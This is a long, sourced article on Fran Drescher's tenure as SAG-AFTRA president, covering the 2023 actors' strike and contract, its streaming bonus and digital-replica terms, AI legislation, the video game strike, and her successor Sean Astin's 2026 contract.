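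Ted Sarandos, the co-chief executive of Netflix, called the union's demand "a bridge too far", as KALW's *Contract talks between Hollywood studios and actors break down again* (2023) reports. The studios had offered the actors a bonus for hit shows, similar to the one in the writers' new contract. The union accused the studios of "bullying tactics" and said their new offer was worth less than the one they made before the strike.

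The sides eventually resumed talks and reached a tentative agreement on 8 November, after 118 days. The negotiating committee approved it unanimously and suspended the strike from 12:01 a.m. the next day.

### Did Drescher prolong the strike?

A Reuters profile that Rappler published in November gives two very different accounts of Drescher as a negotiator. Kate Bond, an actor, called her "a really good wartime president", and another actor, Alex Plank, said he had been sceptical until he saw her lead. Anonymous studio executives said she had prolonged the strike while enjoying her biggest role in years. They complained that she lectured them in private much as she did in public.

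The executives also objected to her 42-member negotiating committee. Some members earned less than the $26,470 a year required for the union's health plan, and one studio chief said, "We're negotiating with people who have nothing to lose." Drescher had wanted a committee that represented everyone the contract covered. She told Next Avenue that she extended the committee's preparatory meeting from the usual two days to eight and that most of its decisions were unanimous "because I forced us to listen". The studio chief may have been right that low earners were more willing to stay on strike, but they also most needed a better contract.

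Drescher brought a heart-shaped plush toy, a gift from a young fan, to the talks and set it in front of her, opposite Disney's chief executive, Bob Iger. When reports of this appeared in October, union members took them as an attempt to make her look foolish and carried their own plush toys on the picket lines. Drescher replied that she did not need to "emulate a masculine energy to be a good leader".

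Drescher's manner in negotiations can't explain the first 80 of the strike's 118 days, when the two sides held no talks, and it was the AMPTP that walked out in October. The executives' complaint is more plausible for the last four weeks. She had held out for a subscriber fee worth roughly $500 million a year and settled for a bonus that Kay (2023) values at $120 million over three years, less than a tenth as much per year. She didn't win a share of revenue, but she used the strike to get more of nearly everything else. The studios had been offering the same general pay rise the writers got, which was 5% in the first year, and the actors ended up with 7%. They also won a fund to share part of the bonus more widely, and stricter rules on AI.

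### Pay and health contributions

In *Voting Open* (2023), a SAG-AFTRA letter, Drescher and Crabtree-Ireland urged members to accept the deal, which they valued at more than $1 billion in new pay and benefit funding. The figure was the union's own projection for a contract that would run until 30 June 2026. Most minimum rates rose by 7% at once, 4% in July 2024 and 3.5% in July 2025, about 15% in all. Background actors got 11% at once and then the same later increases.

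The contract also partly met the demand that had dominated Modine's campaign in 2021. It raised the caps on the earnings that count towards studios' health and pension contributions to $25,000 for a half-hour episode and $35,000 for an hour-long one. The new caps were well below what Membership First had calculated from inflation, but the union expected the increase to bring the plans more than $180 million. Drescher's committee also got the other studios to accept the 18-month limit on keeping series regulars waiting that it had won from Netflix.

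### How the streaming bonus works

The bonus applies to high-budget programmes made for subscription streaming services. The service divides the hours that domestic subscribers streamed in the first 90 days by the programme's running time to get the number of "views". If the number of views is at least 20% of the number of domestic subscribers, the producer owes a bonus.

SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Memorandum of Agreement* (2023) has an example, "Program XYZ". Its season lasts 5.8 hours, and subscribers stream it for 70 million hours on a service with 50 million domestic subscribers:

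- 70 million ÷ 5.8 = about 12.1 million views;
- 12.1 million ÷ 50 million = 24.1%, which is enough for a bonus.

The total bonus equals the fixed residual for that year. Three-quarters of it goes to the performers on the show. The rest goes to a fund for other performers on streaming programmes by the same producer. The fund's trustees, half from the union and half from the AMPTP, decide how to share the money. A show can qualify again in later years if enough people still watch it.

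The union's calculations in SAG-AFTRA's *Streaming Residuals Gains* compare first-year residuals for one episode on a large service such as Netflix, Hulu or Disney+:

| Performer | 2020 contract | 2023 contract, no bonus | 2023 contract, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day player on minimum pay plus 10% | $1,084.57 | $1,375.71 | $2,407.49 |
| Guest star or regular, half-hour episode | $2,850.39 | $3,462.48 | $6,059.34 |
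| Guest star or regular, one-hour episode | $4,055.98 | $4,926.96 | $8,622.18 |

The bonus more than doubles what these performers would have received under the old contract. Without the bonus, they still get 21% to 27% more, mainly because the studios agreed to pay more for foreign viewing.

Few shows were likely to qualify. The journalist Lucas Shaw, using figures from the data company Digital-i, estimated that only 4% of Netflix's original programmes from 2022 would have earned the similar bonus in the writers' contract, according to Shorenstein Center's *For Every Hit TV Show, There Are More Than 100 Misses*. In an interview, Michigan Public's *Fran Drescher tells NPR the breakthrough moment that ended the Hollywood strikes*, Ailsa Chang told Drescher that the figure was under 5% and asked for her view. Drescher replied that 20% of viewers was "basically a thimble size", and that the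 shows that reached it would have gone into reruns on ordinary television.

The first point is wrong, though the second is a fair defence of paying extra for hits. On a service with 50 million subscribers, a show needs the equivalent of 10 million complete viewings in three months to qualify for the bonus. The fund does not solve this problem, because its money comes from the same few hits. Performers began receiving bonuses in October 2024. The A.V. Club's *Only 4% of streaming output qualifies as a hit* reports that fewer than 30 Netflix titles reached the writers' threshold in 2025.

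Performers can't easily check the results. The streaming services must give the union viewing figures for each show, but at most six union representatives may see them, and those representatives may share only industry-wide totals with members.

### Digital replicas and synthetic performers

The new rules on digital replicas depend on how a studio makes the replica and where it is used. If a studio scans an actor for a film and uses the replica in scenes the actor would otherwise have performed, it must pay for the days the work would have taken in person, plus any residuals. For instance, a studio may hire an actor for one day and use a replica to complete a role that would once have taken a week. The studio estimates the number of days itself but must do so in good faith. It owes nothing extra if the actor's existing fee would have covered the work.

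Consent must be "clear and conspicuous", and the actor must sign or initial it separately after receiving a "reasonably specific" description of the intended use. To put the replica in a different film, the studio must ask again and negotiate a new payment. It can't get this consent when it first hires the actor, except for named projects in a planned series such as a trilogy. The union largely won the October argument on this point. A studio that builds a replica from existing material, without hiring the actor, also needs consent and must negotiate a payment, but the contract sets no minimum.

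A studio does not need consent for ordinary post-production changes, or if a scene remains "substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded". It is not allowed to use replicas to avoid hiring the required number of background actors. If a studio breaks these rules, an arbitrator can award money but cannot order the studio to remove the replica.

The protection against synthetic performers was much weaker. A studio that wanted to use one in a human role had to notify the union and bargain over "appropriate consideration, if any". It needed an actor's consent only if it put that actor's name and a facial feature, such as the eyes or nose, into a prompt and the actor's feature was recognisable in the result. The contract did not stop studios from training AI on members' past performances. The studios agreed only to meet the union regularly to discuss possible payment. The union announced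 further protections against synthetic performers in its 2026 contract, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Actors union approves 4 year contract with studios and streamers* (2026).

### The ratification dispute

Justine Bateman, an actor and filmmaker who advised the union on AI, had admired Drescher's unconventional way of bargaining. But she was against any generative AI in entertainment, and she opposed the deal as soon as she saw its terms. She compared its allowance for synthetic performers to the union approving the use of non-union actors, mxdwn reports. She said members should vote yes only "if they don't want to work anymore", according to TheWrap's *Justine Bateman Slams SAG-AFTRA Deal’s AI Provisions*. She also argued that films without human actors would need no sets or crews, so the union had thrown "every crew member under the bus".

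"Nobody was thrown under the bus," Drescher told members on a video call. Screen Daily reports that she also accused critics of pursuing a "personal agenda" and referred to "low-level people" and "naysayers". This was a poor answer from someone who had promised a union in which everyone felt heard, and it did not address Bateman's comments about synthetic performers.

Modine voted against the deal as a board member. Dalton (2023), in *SAG-AFTRA strike that crippled Hollywood is officially over*, quotes his objection that it was "purposefully vague" and that "consent is surrender". Sharma, who had praised Drescher's handling of the Netflix talks, likewise said that an actor who must agree to a replica to get a job has no real choice, and called this "coercion". *Inside the SAG-AFTRA collective bargaining agreement* (2023), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, supports his factual premise that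 the contract did not prevent producers from making a scan a condition of employment.

Drescher had a better answer to critics of the AI terms in general. "Let's get the language on the page," she said at an event reported in the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA leaders defend AI protections* (2023), because without any there would be "nowhere to start to build". She told NPR that she expected to fight over AI for a very long time, since three months in that field was like a year. Crabtree-Ireland added that no strike, however long, could have stopped the technology. He was probably right that the studios would never have accepted Bateman's ban, but the union might still have got firmer limits on training or on scans as a condition of work. Brock Powell, a voice actor who voted no, warned that concessions in one contract are hard to reverse in the next.

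The national board had approved the agreement with 86% in favour. Under pressure from members who found the summary inadequate, the union took the unprecedented step of releasing the full 128-page draft more than a week before voting closed. On 5 December, it announced that members had ratified the contract by 78.33% to 21.67%, on a turnout of 38.15%. The Los Angeles Times article *SAG-AFTRA members easily ratify new contract after actors’ strike* reports that this was the union's highest turnout in a ratification vote. The majority was slightly larger than in 2017 and 2020, when there had been no strike, but well below the 92% of 2014. Crabtree-Ireland thought the vote in favour would have been about 99% without the AI terms.

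## The second term, AI legislation and the handover to Sean Astin

Crabtree-Ireland believed AI was almost the only reason members voted against the 2023 contract, and Drescher talked about it often in her second term. In her speech at the union's SAG Awards on 24 February 2024, she warned that AI would trap people in "a matrix where none of us know what's real". She added that the world might not need an invention whose inventor "lacks empathy and spirituality". TheWrap's *Fran Drescher Warns ‘AI Will Trap Us in a Matrix’* interpreted this as a criticism of the companies behind tools such as Sora, OpenAI's video generator.

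Drescher made the best case for her concern about pay and consent in Backstage's *Fran Drescher Gives Advice to Aspiring Union Members*, an interview from late 2024. She called AI a "huge threat" and said she expected studios to misuse it. Acting is "hit and miss", she said, but the "megacorporations" that own film and television "expect a certain yield every quarter", so they cut corners and avoid risks. She proposed that companies ask performers before copying them and pay them for the copy.

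She gave no argument for her warning about deception, although examples were available. CBS News' *California bills protecting actors, performers from A.I. replicas signed into law* cites a viral song from 2023 that imitated the voices of Drake and The Weeknd, and a robocall some months later that imitated President Joe Biden. Her remark about inventors was weaker still. She repeated it to Backstage without explaining how anyone would judge an inventor's empathy, or why it would matter to an actor who lost work to the invention. She came closer to an argument that September, when she said that clever inventors don't think through what happens "when humans don't have a place to make a living".

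Drescher also told Backstage that SAG-AFTRA was the first American union to make AI a negotiating point, but the writers' union had gone on strike over AI and other issues two months before the actors did, and it settled first.

### Bills in Washington and Sacramento

A union contract binds only the companies that sign it, so SAG-AFTRA also wanted laws. Drescher backed the No AI FRAUD Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House of Representatives in January 2024. It would have given everyone a federal property right in their voice and likeness, and let them or their heirs sue over unauthorised AI copies. Free-speech groups objected that its broad wording could also cover parody and commentary. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

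In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills at the union's headquarters in Los Angeles, with Drescher sitting next to him. One of them, AB 1836, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, prohibits companies from using a digital replica of a dead performer without the estate's consent. It removed earlier exemptions for film and television.

AB 2602, by Assemblymember Ash Kalra, covers contracts that let a company use a digital replica in place of the performer's own work. SAG-AFTRA summarizes the law as requiring both a "reasonably specific description" of the intended uses and representation of the performer by a lawyer or a union. The statute is weaker, because it makes a clause unenforceable only if both are missing. It most helps people without a union contract, and Kalra gave voice actors in audiobooks and video games as examples. Newcomers are the most likely to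 sign contracts with very broad terms. The union's general counsel, Jeffrey Bennett, told CBS News that he had often seen contracts covering a person's likeness "in any and all mediums" or "in perpetuity".

At the signing, Drescher said, "They say as California goes, so goes the nation!" She added that AI threatened workers in every industry and that society should introduce technology only with "extreme caution". She took a similar view of household chemicals. Drescher was the public face of the two laws, but others did much of the work. Bennett said the union had "basically drafted the bills" with the legislators' offices, while Crabtree-Ireland credited Fisher with lobbying the governor and Long with testifying to the state senate.

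A week later, Drescher joined more than 125 people from the entertainment industry in asking Newsom to sign SB 1047, which aimed to prevent AI catastrophes rather than protect performers' likenesses. The bill, written by state senator Scott Wiener, covered the largest AI models, those that cost more than $100 million to train. According to Government Technology's *Celebrities Urge California Governor to Sign AI Safety Bill*, developers would have had to give their safety plans to California's attorney general and have a way to shut their models down. The attorney general could have held them liable for serious harm from a model they controlled.

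The signatories, who included Crabtree-Ireland and Sean Astin, thanked Newsom for the performers' bills and said this one was "about protecting everyone". They said leading engineers and academics took the dangers seriously, even though "billionaire opponents" called them fantastical. More than 100 current and former employees of AI-related companies also supported the bill.

Meta, OpenAI and several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed SB 1047. The Democrats said it could stifle innovation and that Congress was already working on AI. Supporters answered that Congress was usually slower to regulate technology, and the fate of the No AI FRAUD Act supports their point. Newsom had said that on bills like this a lot depended on "who the last person on the call was". He vetoed the bill on 29 September, objecting that it targeted models based on their size and cost rather than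 how dangerous their use was. A year later he signed a narrower bill by Wiener, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

Drescher's support for SB 1047 shows that she meant what she said about AI threatening more than actors. But she was one of the bill's many supporters, and her union's expertise was in digital replicas and contracts.

### The video game strike

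When Drescher met with Newsom, some of her members were already on strike over AI. The union's Interactive Media Agreement, which covers voice acting, motion capture and stunt work in video games, had expired in November 2022, and the two sides extended it month by month while they negotiated. In September 2023 members authorized a strike with 98.32% in favour. Drescher and Crabtree-Ireland announced the strike on 25 July 2024, and it began the next day. About 2,600 people stopped work for companies including Activision, Electronic Arts, Disney Character Voices and Warner Bros. Games.

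Voice actors are easier to replace with replicas than screen actors because a game may use only their voices. Crabtree-Ireland accused the companies of wanting a "repository of actors and performances" to use without informed consent or fair pay. The union also said that the companies' AI terms did not treat all motion-capture actors, whose movements are turned into animation, as performers. Anyone the companies left out would have had no protection from AI.

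The union tried out its own terms with companies willing to sign. By early September 2024, interim or low-budget agreements covered 80 games, so actors could work on those games during the strike. Drescher called these deals "AI being done right". They set minimum pay for making a digital replica and required informed consent before a company could keep using it for development or training. The deals showed that some developers would accept these terms, but left open whether the largest publishers would.

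By March 2025 the two sides had agreed on pay but were still "frustratingly far apart" on AI, according to the union. In May the companies made what they called their last offer. They dropped a proposal that would have let them buy unlimited use of a replica, and agreed to pay for a replica's work at rates comparable to the performer's own. That month, the union filed a labour complaint against a subsidiary of Epic Games for using AI to voice Darth Vader in *Fortnite* without notifying the union.

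By then, some voice actors were calling for an end to the strike. One of them, Allegra Clark, said that the big companies were already looking for actors outside the United States. Other actors wanted to hold out. The union reached a tentative agreement on 9 June and suspended the strike two days later. Michigan Public's *Performers and video game companies reach deal that ends nearly yearlong strike* (2025) describes the agreement as including "guardrails" on AI.

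Members ratified the video game contract on 9 July 2025 by 95.04% to 4.96%. Graphic Policy's *SAG-AFTRA Members Approve the 2025 Video Game Agreement* (2025) lists pay rises of 15.17% at once and 3% each November through 2027, which compound to almost 26%. Companies must tell performers how they will use a digital replica and get their consent. Performers can suspend that consent during a strike, which stops companies from using their replicas to produce new material.

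In a statement quoted by Bleeding Cool, Drescher said the strike had "provided the necessary leverage". The timing supports her claim, since the companies gave up the unlimited buyout ten months into the strike, after the dispute over pay had ended. The harm the strike did is harder to assess. Critics accused the union of dragging out the talks, and actors lost almost a year of work at a time when publishers could hire elsewhere. HoYoverse, the developer of *Genshin Impact*, was not an official target of the strike, but it recast several roles after their actors refused to work without a union agreement.

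Drescher was less involved in this contract than in the 2023 one. Sarah Elmaleh chaired the negotiating committee, and Drescher credited her with staying "steadfast through three years of hard bargaining".

### The 2025 election

Drescher did not stand for a third term as president. She had indicated in early 2024 that she would not lead the next negotiations with the AMPTP, due in 2026. Maddaus (2025), in *Fran Drescher Won’t Seek Another Term as SAG-AFTRA President*, wrote that people in the union had known of her plans for some time before the union published the list of candidates on 8 August 2025. He thought she had largely achieved her aim of uniting the union's factions, partly by taking them on strike together. Unite for Strength and Membership First had both supported her "unity ticket" in 2023.

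Her departure also drew unexpected praise from Charles Rivkin, head of the Motion Picture Association, which lobbies for Netflix, Disney and other large studios. He called her "a great friend and a powerful partner" (Motion Picture Association, 2025). Studio executives speaking anonymously during the strike had been much ruder about her. The A.V. Club's *Fran Drescher isn't running for SAG-AFTRA president again* reports that she once asked Iger whether he was an "ignoramus". Rivkin had worked with her on policy, where studios and actors often want the same things, so his praise is weak evidence of how the studios found her as a negotiator.

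Two candidates ran to succeed Drescher. She endorsed Sean Astin, an actor known for *Rudy* and *The Lord of the Rings*, who had served on the national board and the 2023 negotiating committee. His mother, Patty Duke, had been president of the Screen Actors Guild in the 1980s. Astin's opponent was Chuck Slavin, a background and independent-film actor on the union's New England board, who had supported Gilbert-Dunbar against Drescher in 2023.

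Slavin wanted better residuals, stronger AI protections and wider access to benefits. He told Lee (2025), in *Who's leading SAG-AFTRA next?*, that members were getting only "a rearrangement of the deck chairs on the Titanic". Drescher had used nearly the same image to describe the studios' offers in her strike speech. In Erie News Now's *SAG-AFTRA 2025 Elections Underway* (2025), Slavin said 90% of members were not earning a pension or health coverage. His running mate, Peter Antico, called this the lowest level in the union's history.

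Neither man offered evidence for these figures. Even if they are right, they partly reflect how many members get little or no acting work, which a contract can't do much about. But the complaint had persisted through two presidencies. It helped end Carteris's time in office, and Drescher's higher contribution caps brought the health plan more money without making it much easier for low earners to qualify.

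Astin won on 12 September 2025 with 79% of the vote, 16,143 to 4,228, according to Bleeding Cool. Fewer members voted than in either of Drescher's elections, and Newser's *Actors Union Elects Sean Astin* puts turnout at 17.34%.

| Year | Winner | Votes | Runner-up | Votes | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Fran Drescher | 16,958 | Matthew Modine | 15,371 | 26.49% |
| 2023 | Fran Drescher | 23,080 | Maya Gilbert-Dunbar | 5,276 | 22.84% |
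| 2025 | Sean Astin | 16,143 | Chuck Slavin | 4,228 | 17.34% |

Astin won his landslide with fewer votes than Drescher received in her narrow 2021 win. The end of the factional contest probably explains much of this, since nobody was working as hard to bring out voters. Members were a little less content with the union's finances. Antico won 35% of the vote for secretary-treasurer against Astin's running mate, Michelle Hurd, up from 30% two years before.

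In an interview with the Associated Press in early 2026, Astin said that Drescher "did a great job" of letting the union's different groups be heard, and that she was right to call this the "secret sauce". He also said that the threat from AI had become "graver" since the strike.

After leaving the presidency, Drescher told Letonja that the job had been very challenging from beginning to end and that the strike had been the hardest part. She said she had seen a danger that other members and the staff did not yet recognise. In her view, the union would never have caught up if it had not won new income from streaming and new barriers against AI "right then and there". She was proudest of keeping 160,000 members "with one voice".

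She exaggerated on both points. More than a fifth of those who voted on the 2023 contract rejected it, and Astin remembers "great urgency" about AI in the union's own negotiating room. She was more modest about what remained to be done, and still wanted actors to have a larger share of subscription revenue, which she had failed to get in 2023. Audacy's *Sean Astin elected president of SAG-AFTRA* reports that some voters also wanted better streaming residuals.

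### The 2026 contract

Astin and Crabtree-Ireland began talks with the AMPTP in February 2026. They paused in March so that the studios could negotiate with the writers, resumed in late April and announced a tentative agreement on 2 May, without a strike. In June members ratified it with 91.42% in favour on a turnout of 19.25%, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. The majority was much larger than in 2023, but only about half as many members voted.

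The biggest change to the AI terms concerned synthetic performers, the weakest part of Drescher's contract. In 2025 an AI-generated "actress" called Tilly Norwood had caused an uproar in Hollywood and drawn attention to this weakness. Under the 2023 terms, a studio that wanted to use a synthetic performer had only to notify the union and bargain over payment, if any. Now it must show that the character would bring "significant additional value" to the production compared with both a human performer and a digital replica of one. Crabtree-Ireland told TheWrap that the comparison with replicas matters because the two technologies can do much the same things, but an actor has a right to consent and payment when replicated. A studio that only wants AI's capabilities could therefore use a replica and pay an actor.

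If the two sides cannot agree, the union can go to an arbitrator and seek damages that are not limited to what a human would have earned for the part. If damages were capped at that amount, a studio that lost would owe no more than if it had hired an actor.

The contract does not define "significant additional value". The union expects the test and the threat of arbitration to limit synthetic performers to a few unusual cases, according to *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*, but that depends on how arbitrators read the phrase. Still, Bateman had compared the 2023 deal to approving non-union actors, and the new one at least makes studios justify using synthetic performers.

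The union made less progress on AI training. In the 2023 contract, the studios agreed only to regular meetings about possible payment. They have since agreed that if they license material for training, they will meet the union and bargain over any compensation. *DGA Members Ratify Four-Year Contract* says the directors and writers have the same term. The term guarantees performers no money and does not obviously apply to a studio that trains a model on its own films.

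Astin's committee also built on Drescher's streaming bonus. For each qualifying show, the payment to the shared fund rises from 25% of the performers' residuals to 35%. The union had wanted a lower threshold for the bonus but did not get one, so the money still comes from a few hits. Under the contract, the separate SAG and AFTRA pension plans will merge by January 2028, almost 16 years after the unions merged.

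The new contract runs for four years, until 30 June 2030, instead of the usual three. Media City Groove reports that some members thought this too long when AI was changing so fast. Drescher herself had said in 2023 that three months in AI was like a year.

### Back to acting

Drescher returned to screen acting before she left office, when the director Josh Safdie cast her in *Marty Supreme* as the mother of a table tennis player played by Timothée Chalamet. The A.V. Club's *Fran Drescher will mother Timothée Chalamet's Marty Supreme, and more casting news* reports that it was her first role since the strike.

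The strike had helped her get it. She and Safdie had been working on another film, which he shelved because of the strikes, and they became friends because she "always took his call" during the negotiations. Fox News' *Fran Drescher described why she believes 'The Nanny' still resonates with fans* quotes her telling *People* magazine that she had feared she might never work again, because she had gone up against "the kings of our industry" and would have been on any blacklist. She thought the strike had "elevated" her instead.

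There is little sign that the major studios Drescher fought have blacklisted her. *Marty Supreme* came from A24, which is not one of them, but she has also appeared in *The Comeback* for HBO Max, which belongs to one. She played Bobbi Flekman again in *Spinal Tap II: The End Continues* and is still writing the stage musical of *The Nanny* with Jacobson. *Quote Of The Day By 'The Nanny' Star Fran Drescher* (Keates, 2026) repeats her account that in 2023 the studios thought of her as the Nanny and expected to "wipe the floor with her in two minutes".

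Drescher told *People* that she might not get leading roles in films and did not mind, because carrying a film is a lot of work and she likes her "play time". In October 2026, however, the German broadcaster ARD announced that she would play a leading role in the second season of *Die Zweiflers*, a series about a Jewish family in Frankfurt whose delicatessen faces insolvency. *Fran Drescher, the Nanny Star, Joins The Doubters Cast* (Ellerton, 2026) reports that the series' creator, David Hadda, called Frankfurt "a bit like Germany's New York" and wanted a Jewish icon from New York itself. The six new episodes will be available from 15 January 2027.
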